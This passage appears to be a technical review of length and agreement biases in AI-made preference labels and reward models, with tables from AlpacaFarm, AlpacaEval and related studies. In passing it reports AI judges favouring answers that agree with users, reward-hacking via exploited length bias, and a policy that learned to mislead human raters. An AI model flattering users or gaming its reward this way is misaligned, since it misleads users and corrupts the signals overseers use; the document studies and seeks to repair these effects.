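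### How a model produces labels

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, used a typical procedure to collect AI labels. They prompted GPT-4 to act as an impartial judge, explain its assessment and finish with a letter for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. GPT-4 tends to favour the answer that comes first, so in one experiment they asked twice with the order reversed and counted contradictory verdicts as a draw. Each AI label cost about $0.05, compared with about $0.75 for a human label in another study. They also describe earlier work by Bai and colleagues (2022), who used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness.

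In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted AI labels that imitated crowd workers, including their inconsistency. They built 13 annotators from three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003), varying the prompts and the worked examples. They told one GPT-4 annotator to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. They also reversed a random quarter of the choices in the training labels. A thousand of these labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human labels.

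The human labels came from 16 Mechanical Turk workers, chosen from 34 because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. The researchers later dropped a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. Both steps probably made the human labels more similar to the AI labels than labels from an unselected group would have been.

### The same answers judged by people and by models

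The documentation for AlpacaEval, the benchmark that grew out of this work, compares AI annotators with crowd workers on about 650 pairs. Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page reproduces this documentation. *PARIKSHA* (2024) made a similar comparison for answers in several languages. The table gives the share of pairs in which each group chose the answer described.

| Source and year | Answer chosen | People | AI annotator | AI share |
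|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlpacaFarm*, 2023 | Longer | 62% | Pool of 13 | 64% |
| *AlpacaFarm*, 2023 | Contains a list | 69% | Pool of 13 | 63% |
| Saito and colleagues, 2023 | Longer | about 58% | GPT-4 | 61–72% (estimate) |
| Saito and colleagues, 2023 | Longer | about 58% | GPT-3.5 | 67–76% (estimate) |
| Ecosyste.ms, 2024 | Longer by over 30 characters | 64% | GPT-4, four prompts | 60–74% |
| Ecosyste.ms, 2024 | Longer by over 30 characters | 64% | ChatGPT | 59% |
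| Ecosyste.ms, 2024 | Longer by over 30 characters | 64% | Llama 3 70B | 79% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | Written for detail, against a standard answer | 61.6% | GPT-4 | 65.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | Written for brevity, against a standard answer | 10.8% | GPT-4 | 16.0% |
| *PARIKSHA*, 2024 | Longer by 40–100 words | slightly more than the AI judge | A single language model | about 60% |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025 | More agreeable | about 50% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 75–85% |

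Most of these figures show an association between length and preference, because the longer answers may also have been better. But people and models judged the same answers, so any difference between them within a row comes from the judges.

Most differences in length preference between AI models and people are small, and they go in both directions. Llama 3 70B is an exception, with a much stronger preference for longer answers than people have. The prompt mattered about as much as whether a person or a model did the labelling. GPT-4 chose the longer answer 60% of the time with one prompt and 74% with another, so the developer who writes the prompt partly determines how far the labels lean towards longer answers.

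Saito and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 prefers longer answers more than humans do. They compared GPT-4's choices with the human labels in HH-RLHF and measured

$$V = P(\text{AI disagrees} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{AI disagrees} \mid \text{person chose longer}).$$

V was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. A positive V doesn't by itself show that a model prefers longer answers more than people do. If one person chooses the longer answer 58% of the time, a second person who independently does the same will disagree with 58% of the first person's "shorter" labels and 42% of the "longer" ones, so V is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16.

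The observed values are too large for that explanation, though. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that the chosen answer was longer in 58% of their HH-RLHF test pairs. If the same share held in Saito and colleagues' sample, GPT-4 must have chosen the longer answer in 61% to 72% of pairs to produce a V of 0.328, depending on how often it disagreed with the "longer" labels. These estimates, shown in the table, support the conclusion, but GPT-4's share could be as little as three percentage points above the 58%.

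In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, people may have been more impressed by length than the AI annotators were. People gave ChatGPT, which was limited to short answers averaging 333 characters, a 53% win rate against Davinci003. They gave 55% to a much smaller Llama model trained by reinforcement learning on human labels, which wrote answers about twice as long. The AI annotators gave ChatGPT 61% and the Llama model trained on AI labels 47%. However, all 13 AI annotators used ChatGPT or closely related models, and language models can favour text from related models.

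### Whether a developer can exploit an AI judge's taste for length

An AI judge with the same average preference as people might still be easier to exploit. AlpacaEval at first did not correct for length because people had similar biases on its data. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) then found that telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, instead of as concisely as possible, raised its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. The paper suggests that people's biases probably could not be exploited to this extent.

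Figures from Hu and colleagues cast doubt on that suggestion. When they asked GPT-4 for detail instead of brevity, its win rate rose by 50 points when GPT-4 judged the answers and by 51 points when people did. Some of that increase reflects the extra information in detailed answers, but people were evidently no harder to sway than GPT-4.

The evidence for a difference is stronger when whole models are ranked. Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking was not corrected for length, so GPT-4, AlpacaEval's judge, probably gave length more weight than Arena's voters did. Open-source models trained with RLHF fell furthest after the correction. Dubois and colleagues think their developers had exploited the judge's bias,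 which would widen a gap that was small when the benchmark began.

### Agreement and the judges of 2025 and 2026

AI judges differ most clearly from people in how often they prefer responses that agree with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave three AI judges the same edited pairs that their human raters and reward models had assessed. The judges chose the version that validated the user's opinion in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while the majority of raters chose it in about half.

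The judges may have had only a slight preference for agreement but applied it very consistently, which would make it look strong when verdicts are counted. That could explain why their share is so far above 50%, but not why people showed no preference. With 85 clear human majorities, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, too small to account for the difference. A developer who replaced these raters with one of the judges would therefore have introduced a bias towards agreement.

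Saito and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned to prefer longer answers by imitating human feedback. If the judges learned to prefer agreement the same way, the feedback would have had to come from people other than these raters, perhaps users who rated answers to their own prompts. The judges could also have acquired this preference without raters, since Huang and Cai found sycophantic behaviour in models before any preference training.

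The reward models in the same experiment chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, even though most of their training labels also came from a machine, so AI-made labels evidently don't all favour agreement. The machine-made labels in their training data came mainly from another reward model, which scores each answer separately, while the three judges read both answers and gave a verdict.

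Recent AI judges also differ on length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five, and most favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the shorter version was missing part of the answer, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also marked down answers padded with filler. AI labels therefore need not favour longer answers. It is harder to say which judge is closest to people, since the test compared the judges with each other and with the way the pairs were built.

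*AudioJudge* (2025) examined pairs of spoken answers from Chatbot Arena that people had rated as ties. Every AI judge chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one. This suggests that the judges add a preference for length where people have none. But people with a mild preference for longer answers would also rate some pairs as ties, so the result doesn't prove that people were indifferent to length.

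### Training on each kind of label

AlpacaFarm also serves as a retraining experiment. Dubois and colleagues collected human and AI labels for the same 10,000 instructions, with answers from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained reward models on each set of labels. They then measured the length of the answers these reward models selected.

| Selection method | Average length with human labels | Average length with AI labels |
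|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 479 characters | 483 characters |
| Best of 16 | 565 characters | 571 characters |
| Best of 128 | 680 characters | 705 characters |

The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. Reward models trained on labels from people and from AI models pushed strongly towards longer answers, and by almost the same amount, so the bias remained without human raters.

The two reward gaps may still have differed. If the AI annotators' 64% preference for longer answers was measured before the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, the reversals would have reduced it to 57%. An ideal reward model trained on the AI labels would then have the smaller gap. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and random reversals weaken preferences for length and quality alike, so the selected answers could still be about equally long.

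After 80 steps of reinforcement learning, answers averaged 624 characters with human labels and 863 with AI labels. The labels may not be the reason for this difference, because the researchers also made the penalty for drifting from the starting model ten times weaker in the AI case (0.002 instead of 0.02).

When people judged the finished policies against Davinci003, human labels had the advantage.

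| Labels used for reinforcement learning | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Human | 55% |
| One consistent GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| Pool of 13 with random reversals | 43% |

These win rates measure overall preference, so they can't show whether the five-point gap between human and GPT-4 labels comes from style or substance. Longer answers were not necessarily more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model replied in one sentence. The policy trained on human labels wrote a paragraph that called Bismarck the city's mayor, and the one trained on AI labels described tribes called Tubal and Jabal arriving around 2300 BC. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether training improved faithfulness or knowledge.

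*RLAIF vs. RLHF* trained summarisation models on AI labels alone. According to Saito and colleagues, the models came close to human performance. The paper's comparisons adjusted for length.

### Errors that repeat in every label

AI annotators have no quota to meet and don't tire, so they avoid some of the shortcuts that working conditions encourage in human raters. They are also more consistent. In AlpacaFarm's tests, a crowd worker disagreed with the majority of three others about 35% of the time, while a single GPT-4 annotator disagreed with the majority of its own other labels 10% of the time.

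Less noise in the labels can help the reward model by reducing one kind of error in reward learning. In the simulations, best-of-N kept improving as N grew when the researchers left the AI labels unchanged. When they reversed 25% or more of the labels, results got worse once N was too large. However, AI annotators also judged these results. If they favored longer answers both when labeling and when judging, a policy that learns to write longer answers will seem to keep improving.

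Consistent labels can also overstate a slight preference, as majority votes do, if a developer always records the verdict that the model considers more likely. The second version of AlpacaEval avoids this by recording the model's probabilities instead of a single verdict.

For the same reason, asking a consistent model to label the same pair again does little to correct its mistakes. The AlpacaEval documentation reports how often one label from an AI annotator matched the crowd workers' majority label, and how often the majority of four labels from the same annotator did. The last column shows how often the majority of four labels would match if errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, with ties broken at random.

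| Annotator | One label | Majority of four | Majority of four with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | 71.6% | 77% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 67.7% | 75% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 60.6% | 61% |

Four labels from Llama 3 70B were hardly better than one. ChatGPT's labels were so erratic that it gained about as much from extra labels as independent errors would allow, but it still agreed with people least. The last column is somewhat optimistic for the other two, since some pairs are harder than others and the crowd workers' majority is noisy. An annotator can also match that majority more often without being right more often, by sharing the crowd's preference for length. A rule that always picks the longer answer matches the majority 62% of the time.

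Using several models should help more than asking one model several times. Dubois and colleagues found that differences between their 13 annotators came more from the underlying model than from the prompt. But a mixed pool can agree less with people if some of its models are worse judges. The pool's majority verdict differed from the human majority on 38% of pairs, compared with 33% for one of the best GPT-4 annotators alone.

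## Which repair fits which origin

Developers can stop a reward model from favouring long answers without knowing why it does so. The simplest way is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every word. But this penalises a detailed explanation that the user asked for as much as it penalises padding. A repair aimed at the cause can avoid this problem if the developer has identified the cause correctly.

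| Origin | Repair | Main cost | If the real origin is something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine preference | Keep it, or let the score depend on the user and the prompt | Finding out what each user wants | The policy keeps padding answers that raters would reject on reflection |
| Annotation shortcut | More time per comparison, or raters who know the subject | Fewer labels for the same money | The lean stays, and an overfitted model gets worse |
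| Confounded pairs | Add pairs in which length and quality are unrelated | Writing and checking the pairs | The model unlearns a wish for detail that raters really had |
| Overfitting | More labels or stronger regularisation | Labelling, or a less flexible model | The bias stays after the developer has paid for the labels |
| Noisy reading of quality | A stronger backbone, or a reference answer to compare with | Computing power, or writing the references | The model copies its raters' shortcuts more exactly |
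| Backbone | Another backbone, or labels that cover the cue | Retraining, and a new backbone's own leanings | The labels teach the new model the same bias |
| Later optimisation | Stay closer to the starting model, or use a smaller N | Less improvement in quality | The biased scores remain and matter again under stronger optimisation |

### Preferences and shortcuts

If raters still choose the longer answer after reading both properly, the reward model's higher score for it is correct. The developer then has to decide whose preference to follow, because one score per answer can't satisfy both the 60% of people who want detail and the 40% who don't. Letting the value of length vary with the prompt can help. Lamparth and colleagues describe a method by Bu and colleagues (2025) that scores length separately, then adds that score back with a weight learned from the prompt. In one training run,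 a GPT-4o judge preferred the policy trained with this method in 37% of comparisons and an unrepaired policy in 28%, although the repaired policy's answers were shorter.

*BA-DPO* (2026) treats the bias as a property of the raters' labels and estimates a separate coefficient for each rater, which requires data that records who gave each label. The coefficients could show that one rater favors long answers more than another, but not whether that rater values detail or is taking a shortcut.

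Paying for slower or better-informed raters makes sense only if they would choose differently. Suppose an expert label costs five times as much as an ordinary one, so the developer can buy 2,000 labels instead of 10,000. The chance error in the estimated effect of an irrelevant cue then grows from about 0.02 to 0.045. If ordinary raters were using a shortcut that added 0.4 to the label tilt, and the experts don't use it, the switch is clearly worthwhile. If the reward model was overfitting, the switch more than doubles the error that caused the problem. Even when the bias does come from raters, better conditions may not be enough to fix it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a policy learned to mislead people even though its reward model came from judgments made without a time limit.

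### Confounded pairs and noisy readings of quality

These two origins work together. In the earlier linear example, where raters care only about quality, the reward model's weight on length relative to its weight on quality is

$$\frac{b}{a} = \frac{\rho s^2}{1-\rho^2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the training answers and s² is the noise in the model's reading of quality. A developer can reduce whichever is cheaper to change. With ρ = 0.3 and s² = 2, the ratio is 0.66. Halving the noise lowers it to 0.33, and halving the correlation lowers it to 0.31.

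A stronger backbone reduces the noise. To reduce the correlation, developers can add ties that differ only in irrelevant cues, as Moya and colleagues did with hotels. Discarding pairs until length is balanced can instead create a penalty that no rater wanted. Adding ties can also misrepresent what raters want. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time because they like detail, and the developer adds an equal number of such pairs with random winners. The combined labels favour the longer answer only 55% of the time, so the ideal reward gap falls from 0.41 to 0.20.

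Another approach is to have the reward model recover the factors that should affect the reward and leave out the spurious ones. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that this is possible under certain assumptions. Lamparth and colleagues object that the proof assumes a particular causal structure, which preference data can't confirm.

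### Overfitting, the backbone and later optimisation

More labels reduce overfitting slowly, since halving a chance error takes four times as many labels. Averaging an ensemble of reward models also helps, but only with errors the models don't share.

If a reward model inherited a bias from its backbone, developers can retrain on a different backbone or edit the existing model's internal state. Fein and colleagues removed the direction associated with length from five reward models, and their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. How strong the edit should be depends on the model, though. Fully removing the directions associated with stated confidence raised the correlation between a model's preferred confidence label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the Skywork model built on Llama, the same edit lowered the correlation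 from 0.35 to 0.13, so it must have removed useful information along with any bias. As with counterfactual retraining, a successful edit doesn't show where the bias came from.

Weaker optimisation reduces every effect of the reward, including the good ones. Suppose a reward model gives 0.405 points to a long answer and 1 point to an accurate one, and half of the starting model's answers are long and half are accurate, independently. At an optimisation strength of 5, 88% of the policy's answers are long and 99% are accurate. Lowering the strength to 1 cuts the share of long answers to 60%, but it also cuts the share of accurate answers to 73%.

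### Finding the origin in one case

Suppose a team finds that its reward model scores the longer version 0.85 higher in counterfactual pairs, which corresponds to raters choosing it 70% of the time. Several origins could be contributing to this bias, and the team can start with the checks that take the least work.

**Label association.** The team counts how often the longer answer won in the training data and gets 58%. Had the figure been 50%, the labels would be a less likely source, although confounding can hide a real preference for length. Software can look for other cues at the same time. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searched the labelled pairs in RewardBench 2 without using a reward model. Length and formatting were the dominant cues in one subset, and length was linked to a twofold change in the odds of being chosen even in a subset built to be neutral. The team should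 therefore run this check on its test data too. Otherwise, it may grade its repair by the cue it is trying to remove.

The original raters judge 400 of the counterfactual pairs, one verdict per pair. If they chose the longer version about 70% of the time, the model would be copying them and the team could go straight to relabelling. A result near 50% would mean that the model had introduced the bias. Here they choose it 55% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points. Even at 60%, the log-odds of choosing the longer version would be only 0.41, about half the reward gap, so the model is amplifying a slight preference.

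Before buying more labels, the team retrains on a quarter, half and all of its existing ones, several times each. If the gap shrinks steadily as the data grow, more labels should help. If it stays near 0.85, overfitting is unlikely and the team doesn't need to buy more.

To test **another backbone**, the team keeps the labels the same and again repeats each training run. If a stronger backbone narrows the gap, the original one's estimates of quality were probably too noisy. If backbones of similar accuracy produce different gaps, at least some of them have biases of their own. If the gap hardly changes, the team should add pairs that break the link between length and quality.

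**Slower or expert relabelling.** The raters' own 55% preference remains. The team asks a random half of them to judge the pairs again with no time limit and with sources to consult, while the others repeat the task under the original conditions. If only the slower group drops to 50%, the preference was a shortcut. If both groups stay at 55%, the team has reason to treat the preference as genuine. If the slower group rises above 55%, raters value the detail more once they have read it. Using experts is a less clean test because their tastes may differ from users'. This check comes last here because it is expensive and concerns only about 0.20 of the 0.85-point gap.

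### What a length penalty did to confidence and accuracy

A team might skip all this and just penalise length. To test a length penalty, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, using scores from the Llama-based Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score and ran each version with four random seeds.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
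|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Probability of higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones after the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

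The penalty shortened answers as intended, but at a strength of 8 the model became more confident and got many more factual questions wrong. Training without a penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, meaning that repairing one bias redirects optimisation towards another cue. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes words, and that reward models already tend to prefer answers that sound sure.

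The experiment gives clearer evidence of the damage than of how it happened. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not directly test whether the policy had come to rely more on the reward for confidence. They also used only one reward model, one starting policy and one set of prompts, and the 95% interval for accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

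The strength of the penalty also matters. Reinforcement learning had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, so there was little growth to undo. A penalty of 4 brought the length back to roughly where it started, and the changes in confidence and accuracy at that strength were small enough to be due to chance. Clear harm came only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length.

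A penalty on length could also favour answers that agree with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

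### Why a fixed test set can miss the damage

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can in general show whether the repair removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known.

Their proof uses a simple case. The learned reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, although only quality matters. The repair deletes length. If the developer then optimises a policy fully, the repair changes it by

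$$\text{change in confidence} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \text{change in quality} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta},$$

where ρ_LC and ρ_LQ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the starting model's answers. Under the original reward, the push for length also increased whatever went with length in those answers. Deleting length from the reward reverses that side effect, whether it was good or bad. The table applies these formulas to four starting models, with β = 1.

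| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but inflated confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Only the starting model differs between the four rows. The reward model, the repair and the test set are the same, so every test score is the same too. An exception is when the test answers come from the starting model itself. The developer can then reweight them to estimate what the optimised policy would write, but the estimate becomes unreliable if the policy moves towards answers that the starting model rarely gave.

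A correction for length shows the same problem in practice. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usual score of answers of about a given length and subtracts it. The method needs no retraining and assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. Across 33 reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed length penalty left it at 0.21 and suited some models badly because the models' scores are on different scales. When Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for a policy, its win rate at equal length rose by about 7 to 9.5 points.

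Lamparth and colleagues then retested the method on five reward models, using each to pick the best of 64 answers. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation's average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three models that had given longer answers higher scores now gave them lower scores. On mathematics problems, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' edit did better in the same tests, reducing the correlation within prompts to 0.04 and improving the win rate for four of the five models. But Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

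### How to test a repair

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to show that its repair had succeeded. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the repair. Twelve reported better policies but didn't measure enough of the other cues that might have changed. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the repair's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. Most of these repairs may still have worked despite the missing evidence.

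To evaluate a repair, they recommend optimising one policy against the original reward model and another against the repaired one, using best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning. The developer then compares the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the two policies' answers. Any judge of quality should be independent of the reward, or it may share the reward model's errors. Because the outcome depends on the starting model, they advise repeating the test with at least one other starting model from a different lineage.

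They also ask developers to report how widely the scores vary before and after the repair. If a repair halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but the policy behaves as if β had doubled. Its answers may then get shorter merely because the optimisation is weaker. Developers should also compare a correction fitted to AI labels with one fitted to human labels.

If quality falls, the developer should try the repair at several partial strengths. If removing the whole estimated effect of length makes answers worse, but removing half of it makes them better than they were with the original reward model, the full correction was too strong and the developer can keep the weaker version. If answers get worse at every strength, the repair is removing information about quality.

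These tests cover only the cues and kinds of quality that the developer measures. With the strongest length penalty, a team that checked only multiple-choice questions would have found accuracy unchanged and missed the 15-point loss on TriviaQA.
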